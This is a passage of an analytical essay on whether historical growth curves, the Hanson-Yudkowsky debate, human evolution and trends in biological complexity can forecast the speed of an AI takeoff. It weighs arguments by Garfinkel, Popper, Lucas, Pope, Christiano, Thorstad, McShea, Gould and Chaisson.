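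Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), objects that such figures don't exist. The early data are too poor to tell a steady acceleration from one or two separate jumps. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures many of these studies use, defended their early estimates by writing, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but for most places and periods historians have to guess from scattered evidence.

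Suppose population estimates show a doubling between the years 1 and 1000, which is growth of 0.07% a year. If the true population in the year 1 was twice the estimate, there was no growth over that millennium, and if it was half the estimate, the growth rate was twice as high. An error of a factor of two is quite possible for the ancient world, and is as large as the effect the two theories disagree about. Such an error barely changes a graph that runs from four million people to eight billion, so a curve can fit the graph closely without having been tested on the growth rates.

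*Hyperbolic growth* contains some evidence of early acceleration. It lists successive doublings of world output that took about 1,000, 600 and 200 years, the last ending in 1765, before industry had changed much of the world. But the first two intervals depend on the estimates that Garfinkel distrusts. Roodman's test supports the view that growth came in jumps, since actual growth in the nineteenth century was well above what his model of smooth growth predicted. That test uses the better, later data, though it also relies on early figures to fit the model.

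If Garfinkel is right, the record no longer supports a date such as 2047, but that doesn't make another speed-up unlikely. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that a history of separate jumps leaves open whether there could be another. An economist before 1700 who looked at several thousand years of slow growth would have had no statistical reason to expect the industrial revolution.

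Defenders of the long-run view also have a reply that doesn't depend on the fit: the record matters mainly as support for the link between people and ideas, which is plausible even if nobody knows how many people lived in 5000 BCE. Ediev thinks the equation could never have worked as a forecast but agrees that it may have captured a real feedback of this sort. On this view, the important question is what would happen if something replaced the part of the feedback that falling birth rates removed.

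### Workers that money can buy

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the slowdown in population growth cancelled von Foerster's singularity, because a richer world no longer produced correspondingly more people to have ideas. Industrial machinery made up for some of this, and he suggests that AI could go further by turning money directly into researchers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly argues that an economy that depends on human workers can hardly double much faster than every 10 to 20 years unless people have far more children, but that this limit might not apply if machines can do the work.

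Some algebra shows what this would change. Suppose AI can do every job, and let K stand for all the machines, including the AI workers. Output is AK, where A is again the level of technology, and society reinvests a fixed share s of it. Then

dK/dt = sAK

If technology stood still, K would grow exponentially. But AI workers also do research, so A rises as K does. Ideas may get harder to find. Suppose that the number of machines has to grow eightfold for each doubling of technology. A is then proportional to the cube root of K, and

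dK/dt ∝ K^(4/3)

The exponent is above 1, so the growth rate still rises with size and the curve still becomes infinite at a finite date. The exponent is lower when ideas are harder to find, but it stays above 1 as long as more research keeps improving technology in this way. Roodman found that growth could also explode in his richer model, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

This is a much better argument for a speed-up than von Foerster's curve because it explains what was missing after the 1960s and how AI would supply it. The feedback would restart when AI can replace researchers and other workers, but we can't predict when that will be from the history of population or output. The year 2026.87 came from births and deaths under conditions that have ended, so there is no reason to expect AI to follow the same timetable.

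The algebra also depends on AI doing every part of the research. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in almost no time, while people still do the other 10% at the old speed. A project that took ten months would then take about one, however many AI workers the money buys. If the remaining tenth is something like a clinical trial, which has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, it may stay slow even when no human is involved. Research could still go ten times as fast as before, but the feedback would then stop until somebody found a way to shorten the remaining month.

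## The view that causes, not curves, should guide the forecast

The hyperbola for world population fitted almost two thousand years of estimates, then failed because families became smaller. Some writers think curves will always fail forecasters this way, because a curve only describes what a process has done so far. They want forecasts of takeoff to start from the process itself. But nobody has yet seen machines take over improving machines, so a forecaster who gives up the curves has to rely on a theory.

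### Trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper made the general objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which was based on articles from the 1940s. A law of nature, such as the law of gravity, holds everywhere and always, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper thought that a trend could go on for thousands of years and then end within a decade. He accused believers in laws of historical development of mistaking trends for laws, because they couldn't imagine the conditions changing.

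Popper argued that life on Earth has only one history, which isn't enough to test a law about how such histories go. He compared this to watching a single caterpillar, which won't teach even a careful observer that caterpillars turn into butterflies. By this standard, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes a trend rather than a law.

Popper thought a trend could be useful if we can explain it, because we then know which conditions must last for it to continue. In Michael Kremer's account of population growth, for example, the condition was that better technology led to more people. A forecaster in 1960 could have watched for signs that this was ending.

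But another of Popper's arguments is a problem for causal forecasts. The future of society depends partly on future knowledge, and we can't know in advance what people will discover. Anyone who forecasts AI from its causes must therefore guess how hard the unsolved problems are.

### The Lucas critique

Economists learned a similar lesson in the 1970s. The Phillips curve related inflation to unemployment, and seemed to show that a country could have more jobs if it accepted higher inflation. But the US data came from years when the central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped trying, employers and workers began to expect inflation and take it into account, and the country had high inflation and high unemployment together. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a relation between two measured quantities may not hold when the policy behind it changes. He proposed modeling what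 the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and technology, and then working out how people would behave under the new policy.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) applies the Lucas critique to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He once asked Kurzweil why Kurzweil's chart of computing power kept to the same trend even after $1,000 could buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered, on the spot, that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks the trend should instead speed up if engineers start to think faster, because engineers produced it.

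He illustrates this with a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves run on computers, the next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that takes 9, then 4.5, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Running the researchers on their own computers turns the exponential into a hyperbola. (With continuous improvement instead of steps, the same starting pace reaches infinity in about 26 months.)

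Yudkowsky believes in the direction of the change but not in these numbers. A mind a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, and it is hard to believe that a team of such minds would still need 18 months to design the next chip. It is less clear how much time they would save, since they would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

The physicist Enrico Fermi made a good causal forecast about his first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. The neutron level in the pile depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps. After each step, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Somebody who had only a graph of the neutron level would have expected the same after the next step. Fermi used k to predict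 that the level would keep rising, and it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until his team shut the reaction down.

In Yudkowsky's metaphor for AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy, and if it is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion.

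Fermi, though, understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical. Yudkowsky admits that we have no comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind. The reactor example shows that a good theory of causes predicts better than a curve, which few people would dispute, but not that a poor theory does.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, who had forecast the next speed-up from past growth modes, thought Yudkowsky's theory was too untested to use. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about this in late 2008.

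Hanson complains that it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms and concepts. We learn which ones are useful by applying them to familiar things, where we know enough to notice mistakes quickly. For distant and unfamiliar things, he thinks we have little choice but to use concepts that have already worked on familiar ones. He took his own concepts from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them for decades.

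Hanson also gives an example of a feedback loop that disappointed. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better tools, including better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If tools that improve tools lead to runaway growth, the team was well placed to achieve it, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks a few key insights weren't enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

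Yudkowsky could answer that Engelbart's tools never changed their users' brains, so the loop was much weaker than the one he has in mind. This is a real difference, but Engelbart's case shows how hard it is to judge the strength of a loop from a description of it. Hanson adds that economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, which together usually produce ordinary exponential growth. A theorist who considers only two of them can easily get explosive growth on paper.

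Yudkowsky asked in reply how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using concepts tested only before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule may therefore fail for the largest changes, and the arrival of superhuman machines could be one of them.

Yudkowsky's approach doesn't have a track record either. He wondered how surface trends and causal arguments had done when they conflicted, and had trouble thinking of a case. World population is arguably one, and it partly supports both sides. Von Foerster's curve predicted population better than most demographers did for about thirty years, then failed for the reasons described in demographic transition theory.

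Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less in practice than in principle. Hanson saw a 25% to 50% chance that the series of growth modes would *not* continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky wouldn't have bet against someone who in 2008 extended Moore's law to 2015, since human engineers would still be doing the work. They disagreed much more about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

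### Choosing a reference class

Hanson was defending what psychologists call the outside view. People make better predictions about when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they ask when they finished it last year than if they think through the details of this year's plans. The past cases used for comparison are the reference class. For Christmas shopping the choice is obvious, but for takeoff it isn't:

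| Reference class | Who proposed it | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Past improvements in computing power | Kurzweil | The same trend continues, even after machines overtake people |
| Animal brains, humans, farming and industry | Hanson | Within a few years, the economy goes over to doubling every week to month |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | A commenter in an online discussion | Nothing, because all the earlier beliefs were wrong |
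| The origin of life | Yudkowsky, as a guide to size only | A change too large to predict from earlier growth |

We can't use the past data to decide which of these classes to use, because AI has something in common with each of them and we have to judge which similarities matter. AI belongs with farming if the important similarity is a jump in the economy's growth rate, but farming is irrelevant if it is a change in the design of minds, because farmers had much the same brains as hunters. Either choice depends on a belief about what causes growth. Forecasters who take the outside view therefore rely on causal assumptions too, but make them earlier, when they choose the cases.

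This also weakens Hanson's appeal to well-tested concepts. Economists tested their theories of growth on economies run by human minds, which hardly changed over that time. Applying those theories to an economy run by redesigned minds goes beyond the conditions they were tested under, which is what Lucas warned about.

Yudkowsky treats it as a warning sign when everybody has a different "obvious" reference class. He admits that people also disagree about causes, but says he at least knows how to go about settling those disagreements, by checking each proposed cause against the evidence. That is a fair point, although some of the causes that matter most here, such as how hard it is to improve a mind, are very difficult to check. His own argument also relies on history, and his main evidence comes from the evolution of a single species.

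### What human evolution suggests about speed

Yudkowsky says the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, though common estimates of 1,350 and 400 cubic centimetres put the ratio closer to 3.4. (In the debate he also says our brains are three times too large for a primate of our body size, which is a different comparison.) By either ratio, humans got to the Moon without needing a brain a hundred times as large as a chimpanzee's.

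By Yudkowsky's dates, the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He infers that intelligence, at least up to the human level, doesn't run into steeply diminishing returns.

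An obvious objection is that the names of fossils don't mark equal steps in intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that brain size plotted against time also follows a straight line or curves slightly upwards. But he thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works rather than in its size. Brain size is therefore only an indirect measure of what he needs to know.

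His better argument comes from the mathematics of natural selection. In a population of size N, a new gene that gives its bearers a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a gene with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 220,000 years. If the benefits of improvements to the brain had shrunk rapidly, evolution would have slowed drastically.

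This shows that people with better brains kept having more surviving offspring, but not that each change made people much better at thinking. Someone only slightly cleverer than their human rivals may get most of the food or the mates, so the reproductive advantage could stay large while the gains in ability got smaller. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection could have had some effect like this, and says we should discount the evidence to that extent. The same would apply to competition for food and status. Another reason for caution is that only a history that produced humans could have left anyone to examine it.

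In Yudkowsky's argument, the one change from evolution to AI is that an AI could use each improvement to find the next, whereas natural selection improved brains from outside at a roughly constant rate. He compares this to owning a bond, where spending the interest brings in the same amount each year, but using it to buy more bonds produces exponential growth. He concludes that a self-improving AI should either stall or take off very quickly, because growth would be gradual only if further improvements became harder to find at exactly the right rate.

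Self-improvement can probably avoid both stalling and exploding under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky thinks. The world economy has reinvested its output for two centuries without doing either. Yudkowsky answers that people could never reinvest their gains in better brains, and this may be why growth stayed moderate. But AI doesn't improve itself alone. As long as people do part of the research, progress doesn't stop when the machines' contribution is small, and that contribution can grow over several years at a rate researchers can measure.

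### Culture as the bottleneck

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope gave a different explanation of why humans pulled ahead. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, because they mainly pass on genes, which change very slowly. Human culture lets each generation pass on some of what it has learned, so the learning accumulates.

Pope makes a rough estimate of how much this matters. If a brain changes what it has learned twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of the learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The estimate treats one change in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which is hard to check, but even if the result is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance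 about 100 times as fast.

On this account, brains may have improved quite smoothly. The sudden change came when humans found a way around a bottleneck, and Pope argues that AI training has no similar bottleneck. Developers use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than millions of short-lived learners whose knowledge they then delete. They usually train the next model from scratch, but with much more computing power. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier training adds up to only about 11% of the latest run. Preserving everything learned in those earlier runs would help a little, but far less than 100,000-fold.

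Yudkowsky considered this kind of explanation ten years before Pope did. He doubts that culture can be separated from individual intelligence, because chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He also doubts that humans have gained all the benefits of sharing knowledge, and suggests they may be only 1% of the way across the threshold. People pass on ideas slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills.

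He then answers his own point by suggesting that the first 1% may be worth more than the other 99%, since a thousand people who can share a little could outdo a hundred million who can't share at all. He is not fully satisfied with this either, because it doesn't explain why the printing press, which only improved the sharing of knowledge, seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing.

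The way people use AI now also suggests a reply. A model may work out a good deal during a long task, and much of this is lost when the task ends, as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If AI systems could collect what all their copies learn, progress might jump. This looks like a real source of faster progress, though probably a much smaller one than culture was for humans. Developers already use a large share of their computing power for training, so they can't suddenly get a hundred thousand times as much learning as before.

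Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems do more of the research on AI than people do, or if they themselves collect the data they need to learn new skills. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of humans. His argument is therefore about what we can infer from evolution, and it doesn't refute Good's mechanism.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano had objected to the comparison on other grounds in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He argued that if evolution had selected for skill with technology, the small step from chimpanzees to humans would be alarming, because a brain about three times as large, with some adjustments, would have made an enormous difference. But chimpanzees don't survive by doing science. Evolution had hardly selected for the abilities that later made humans so powerful, so simple changes may have improved them a great deal.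 Humans are also better than chimpanzees at what chimpanzees do to survive, but by a much smaller margin.

Christiano thinks progress tends to be smooth in whatever a process selects for, and can be sudden in everything else. AI developers select for usefulness because they want products that people will pay for. He therefore expects usefulness to rise smoothly, although it may rise very fast.

Evolution selected for fitness all along, and humans became extremely successful by that measure too. Christiano answers that natural selection favours genes that help individuals now, and an individual gains little from ideas that will make the whole species powerful thousands of years later.

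His argument is persuasive about evolution but less so about AI, because developers can only select for what they measure. A model trained to predict text or pass programming tests may also become good at something nobody tested. But the ability that matters most for takeoff is doing AI research. Companies have strong commercial reasons to measure and improve that ability, so a sudden jump in it is less likely than a jump in one they ignore.

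Pope's and Christiano's arguments together remove much of the support that human evolution gave to forecasts of a sudden takeoff. The fossil record is still useful evidence against the claim that each small gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, but it is far from enough to support a forecast of a takeoff lasting weeks or months.

### Whether the growth assumptions hold up

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the proposed mechanism of an intelligence explosion. He argues that such an explosion would require strong assumptions about growth, and that defenders of the idea haven't given enough evidence for them.

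One such assumption is the philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which says that if a system is more intelligent by some proportion, the systems it can design will be more intelligent by the same proportion. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises tenfold in 25 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises by more than about 21% in total. A few good early steps would look much the same in either case, and Thorstad thinks we have little reason to expect proportional gains to last as long as an intelligence explosion would need.

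Thorstad gives several reasons to expect less. The easiest ideas tend to get used up first. One slow part of a project can hold up the rest, and hardware has physical limits. He also argues that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at many tasks has improved much more slowly.

Thorstad supports the first of these reasons with a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. However, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-millionfold over roughly the same period. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the same number of chips could have run something like two million times as many of them, while the work became 18 times as hard. Rising difficulty on this scale would not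 have stopped an explosion, assuming that more programs mean proportionally more research and that chip factories could have kept up. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is therefore a more serious objection to an explosion than his point about ideas.

The apparent returns on computing power depend on how one measures performance. In chess, as Yudkowsky notes, exponentially more computing power gives only a linear rise in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The returns look diminishing when measured by rating, but neither rating nor odds is the correct measure of intelligence.

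Chess also shows that software can matter more than hardware. IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 on a machine that ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky compares it with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which was rated 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations a second. If the two ratings are comparable, the newer program would score about 95% against Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power Deep Blue used. But people wrote that software, so the example doesn't show that programs can improve themselves.

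Thorstad is right that anyone who confidently predicts an explosion bears the burden of proof. His argument is weaker support for giving an explosion a low probability, because the claim that returns will fall fast enough to prevent one is also an assumption about growth. The evidence from chips and chess doesn't settle whether returns will fall that fast.

### Forecasts that treat choices as destiny

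*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) approaches these forecasts from the history of technology. It argues that people who disagree about whether advanced AI will transform society differ mostly over whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technology usually takes, rather than over the technology itself. Their answers depend partly on how they interpret the past. On this view, people who call a transformation inevitable need a strong argument, and their belief also has consequences. A government or company that thinks powerful AI is coming whatever it does has a reason to try to build it first.

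A curve makes it easy to forget that a trend depends on people's decisions, because it doesn't show them. The speed of passenger aircraft rose for decades, but the trend stopped after Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976. Physics would have allowed it to continue, but supersonic flights were expensive and loud, and the United States had banned them over land. Moore's law may also have depended partly on decisions. Yudkowsky raises the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations, in which case the curve would have looked smooth even if the engineering got harder at an uneven rate.

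Believers in takeoff can reply that competition leaves each company or country with little choice, because if one stops, another will carry on. This is sometimes true, but competitors can change their behaviour through agreements or laws, so a forecast has to consider that behaviour as a cause, along with chips and research methods. The historical criticism doesn't show that AI will be less powerful than its developers expect. If people decide to build machines that can improve themselves, how fast those machines improve will still depend on the returns to research, which Yudkowsky and Thorstad disagree about.

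## Does life show a rising trend in complexity and information processing?

Turchin, Kurzweil and Modis draw very different forecasts from the history of life, but each assumes that something in that history has been rising. Biologists who have tried to measure such a rise have had trouble establishing it, even though the earth once had only bacteria and now has oak trees and elephants as well. They have also shown that the most complex organisms can become more complex even if evolution doesn't favour complexity.

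### What to count

*Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, by the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea (1996), reviews the evidence for animals. McShea objects to using the familiar sequence from single cells through fish and mammals to humans as evidence of a trend, because even if complexity rises along it, that is only one case, and many other lineages have become simpler. For example, the adult of the barnacle *Sacculina*, a parasite of crabs, is little more than a bag of reproductive tissue with roots.

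McShea measures complexity by counting different kinds of parts and interactions, whether or not they do anything useful, so a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. He accepts this because he wants to test whether complexity correlates with ability, which would be impossible if ability were part of the definition of complexity.

One can count the parts or interactions at a single level, or the nested levels of either. These four kinds of complexity don't have to rise together. A trilobite might have fewer kinds of parts than a human but more interactions among them, just as a balloon can be bigger than a cannonball but lighter. McShea therefore thinks the question of which animal is more complex overall has no answer.

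The number of cell types is the only measure of complexity biologists can apply to nearly all animals. In 1993 James Valentine and colleagues counted the cell types in living species that seem to have kept their group's original body plan, and plotted the counts against the plan's age. The maximum rises over time. But biologists have studied vertebrates, especially humans, much more closely than worms or jellyfish, so they have probably distinguished more cell types in vertebrates. McShea thinks the data would also fit a burst of new cell types early in the history of animals, with little change in the maximum since.

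Counts of larger body parts also suggest that complexity rose and then stopped rising. In arthropods that swim or crawl freely in water, such as shrimps, the average and maximum number of limb types rose for roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. The wavy seams in the shells of ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, became more intricate over the first half of the group's history. After that, the maximum intricacy stopped rising and the average fell slightly.

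The clearest rise in complexity over the whole history of life is in nesting, where smaller units join to form larger ones. Simple cells joined to form complex cells, and complex cells joined to form animals and plants. Above that level the record is mixed, since sponges have become more colonial over time and corals less so. People who rank life by nesting also tend to switch to another measure partway through. Molecules are nested inside cells, but animals with tissues aren't nested inside animals with nervous systems, even though some well-known lists put them at successive levels. McShea similarly objects that he can't find one standard of complexity that all of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's major transitions meet.

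Genome size is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how complex a body is. Some lungfish have more than ten times as much DNA as humans, most of it repetitive. Even within the genome, different measures give different trends. In 2025, Enrique Muro and colleagues compared genes and proteins from 6,519 species and found that the average protein stopped getting longer, at about 500 amino acids, when complex cells appeared. Genes continued to lengthen, mostly by gaining DNA that doesn't code for protein. Complicated instructions also need not produce a complicated result. McShea's example is mayonnaise, which has a difficult recipe but is the same all the way through.

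He found rising trends in most of the groups that researchers had examined, but they had examined few, and they may have chosen those because a rise was already visible. His conclusion in 1996 was "an emphatic agnosticism".

### Gould's wall

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted that the most complex organisms had become more complex, but denied that this showed a general push towards complexity. In his article *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), and at greater length in his book *Full House* (1996), he argued that life had to begin near the lowest possible complexity, which he called the left wall. Lineages could then become more complex but hardly any simpler, so some ended up far from the wall.

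To see how this works, suppose complexity comes in levels, with bacteria at level 0, and life starts as a single lineage at that level. At each step, every lineage splits in two, and one branch moves up a level while the other moves down. A lineage at level 0 can't go down, so one branch moves up and the other stays.

| Steps | Lineages | Lineages at level 0 | Average level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
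| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 252 | 2.08 | 10 |

The highest level rises at every step, even though lineages above the bottom move down as often as they move up. Level 0 remains the most common, with 252 lineages after ten steps, compared with 210 each at levels 1 and 2. Real lineages would move at random instead of splitting evenly, but with enough of them the result would be similar. Gould makes the same point about bacteria, which have always been the most common form of life and are still at the level of complexity where they started.

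The average in this model rises more and more slowly, reaching about 7.5 after 100 steps but only about 15.5 after 400. So random spread alone doesn't explain the acceleration in Kurzweil's charts. To produce acceleration, the model would need another assumption, such as that steps come faster over time.

*The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, a critical essay, takes Gould to mean that natural selection doesn't produce complexity and that organisms reach it by chance. But his argument allows selection to be responsible for every step, including the evolution of eyes and the parasite's loss of legs, as long as it favours simpler bodies about as often as more complex ones.

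The forum post *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* makes a different charge, that Gould deliberately misrepresented other biologists as naive believers in progress. McShea's review partly defends him, since it lists many evolutionists, from Darwin to the 1990s, who thought complexity generally increased, but it also lists several who had doubted this since the 1960s. The random-walk argument does not depend on whether Gould represented his colleagues fairly.

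### Passive and driven trends

McShea calls a trend passive if it comes from spread away from a limit, as in Gould's account, and driven if lineages in general tend to move in one direction. He has used three tests to tell them apart:

1. **The minimum.** If the simplest members of a growing group also become more complex, the trend is probably driven. A minimum that stays where it was is compatible with either kind.
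2. **Ancestors and descendants.** Among lineages far from the lower limit, increases should outnumber decreases if the trend is driven. If it is passive, the two should be about equally common.
3. **Skew within subgroups.** In a passive trend the whole group has a long tail on the complex side, because the wall blocks the other side. A subgroup far from the wall should have no such tail. If the lineage at level 10 in the model splits four more times, its 16 descendants are spread evenly around level 10, from 6 to 14. If real subgroups have the long tail too, the wall can't be the whole explanation.

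McShea tried the first two tests on the backbone, which is convenient because it is a row of similar parts. The vertebrae are much alike in most fish but differ a good deal in mammals, so the maximum difference among vertebrae has clearly risen since vertebrates began. The minimum has stayed at roughly the level of fish.

For the second test, he measured the vertebrae of about 30 living mammals, including squirrels, giraffes and whales, in six dimensions and compared them with the vertebrae of their ancestors. Pobojewski reports in *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says* that most lineages showed no significant change. Among the few that did, descendants were as likely to be simpler as more complex. Both results point to a passive trend.

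However, the study was too small to rule out a modest bias toward increases. If 60% of all changes were increases, thirty comparisons would show a statistically significant excess of increases less than one time in five.

Later studies of mammal backbones have found more direction. Katrina Jones and colleagues tested seven explanations of how the mammal backbone became complex. In *Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity*, Jones reports that the evidence pointed to distinct steps and that they could easily reject a gradual, steady rise. The Stephanie Pierce Lab's *Evolution of complexity* places one step in the cynodonts, the group from which mammals came, and another in a large branch of placental mammals. Both steps seem to coincide with a greater capacity for sustained activity, so selection may have favoured a more varied backbone for a particular way of life.

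A 2023 study of vertebra counts in 1,136 living mammal species also conflicts with McShea's result. In ancestral counts estimated from the mammal family tree, increases in complexity significantly outnumbered decreases. On the skew test, only about a quarter to a third of the long tail came from within subgroups, which suggests that the trend was mostly passive but partly driven. The study used the number of vertebrae in each region of the back, whereas McShea measured their shapes, so both results can be right. The newer result also depends on ancestors reconstructed from living animals, and such reconstructions are least reliable when there has been a trend.

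The strongest case of a driven trend comes from crustaceans, in which many separate lineages evolved more kinds of limbs. A trend can also be partly passive and partly driven, and Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, gives a way to separate the two parts. Whether a trend is passive or driven can also depend on scale. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates how the trend across a large group can be passive even though each smaller group inside it is driven, if some are driven up and others down.

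### The case for a direction

McShea later argued that complexity does tend to rise, though not because it is useful. He and the philosopher Robert Brandon call this the zero-force evolutionary law. In their example, the pickets of a new fence start out identical, but over the years one gets a stain, another loses a chip of paint and a third warps, so the fence ends up with more kinds of parts without anyone intending it.

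The same happens to any two identical parts that change independently. If each moves up or down by one unit at random at every step, half of such pairs differ after one step and 82% after ten. Evolution often supplies identical parts by duplicating a gene or adding a body segment. If McShea and Brandon are right, McShea's backbone study probably found no bias because selection or the way embryos develop was countering the vertebrae's tendency to become different from one another.

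The law predicts that parts will become more different from one another, as the pickets of a fence do when they weather. But a weathered fence keeps animals out no better than a new one. Control and information processing require parts to work together, which the law does not predict, so it gives little support to forecasts about intelligence.

The palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach proposed a different kind of direction in 2000. They divide the history of life into six "megatrajectories":

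1. the origin of life, up to the last common ancestor of everything now alive
2. the spread of bacteria and other simple cells
3. the spread of complex single cells
4. multicellular organisms
5. life on land
6. intelligence and technology

Each major innovation opened up new ways of living and depended on the one before. In this account, life spreads passively until it reaches an upper limit on complexity, and then an innovation removes the limit. Gould's random walk can describe what happens between innovations, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

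The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the futurist Robert Bradbury have added a seventh megatrajectory, which would start with artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as humans. It fits the pattern because machines can live where animals can't, and intelligent life has to build the first ones. But the sequence has no timetable, like Turchin's levels of control, and it doesn't show that another stage must come, because a stage can be necessary for the next one without being enough to produce it.

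Brain size is the measure closest to what forecasters care about. The weight of the brain alone is misleading, since an elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as ours and has a much larger body to run. Dividing by body weight goes too far the other way, because the brain makes up about 2% of a mouse and also about 2% of a human. Biologists therefore compare an animal's brain with the size typical of a mammal that heavy. A common formula for the typical size is

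brain weight = 0.12 × (body weight)^(2/3),

with both weights in grams. For a person of 65 kilograms it gives 194 grams. The real figure is about 1,350, or seven times as much. The ratio is about 1.4 for an elephant and 0.5 for a mouse.

This ratio has risen separately in monkeys and apes, in dolphins and in several other groups, so the rise is hard to attribute to chance in a single lineage. But Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar reported in 2010 that while some groups of mammals showed a clear increase over time, others showed little or none. In roughly the first ten million years after the large dinosaurs died out, the relative brain size of mammals fell because their bodies grew faster than their brains. The ratio can also rise just because a species gets smaller, and it doesn't account for how densely neurons are packed, so it underrates crows and parrots. The evidence fits a push towards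 bigger brains in certain ways of life better than one that acts on animals in general.

### Energy as a measure of everything

Eric Chaisson wants a single measure for stars, animals and machines. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, uses energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by its mass. The Sun releases only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, because it is so heavy. A human body runs at about 2 watts per kilogram, ten thousand times as much. Converted to watts per kilogram, some of his other figures are:

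| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 4 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| Industrial society, about 200 years ago | 30 |
| World average today | 50 |
| ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s | 6 |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s | 32 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| Airliner | 1,000 |
| Military jet | 10,000 |

Chaisson's measure does rise from stars to animals to societies, but he doesn't calculate it the same way throughout. For societies, he divides the energy used by everyone's cars, factories and heating by the weight of the people alone. If he included the weight of the cars and factories, the figure would be far lower and might not have risen at all.

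The measure is even less useful for computers. A laptop weighing about two kilograms scores slightly lower than the Cray-1, although Chaisson says it has roughly the computing power of the early supercomputers. Halving the energy a computer needs for the same computation, without changing its weight, would halve its score. A military jet scores several hundred times higher than a human brain, which uses about 15 watts per kilogram. Chaisson says he is measuring complexity, not intelligence.

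He doesn't use the curve to predict a date. He is sceptical of forecasts in general. He thinks energy rate density often follows an S-curve, and that it is already levelling off for engines and aircraft. His data contain no sign that the technological singularity will be a unique event, which fits his view that it is one transition among many.

This is a fair objection to people who see a break in the curve, but it's less reassuring than Chaisson suggests, because a transition that is ordinary on the scale of the universe can still be a disaster for the species going through it. He points out that earlier transitions led to coexistence, as when plants and animals adapted to each other's benefit, but he also writes that nature has eliminated most of the complex systems that ever existed.

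### Digital and genetic information

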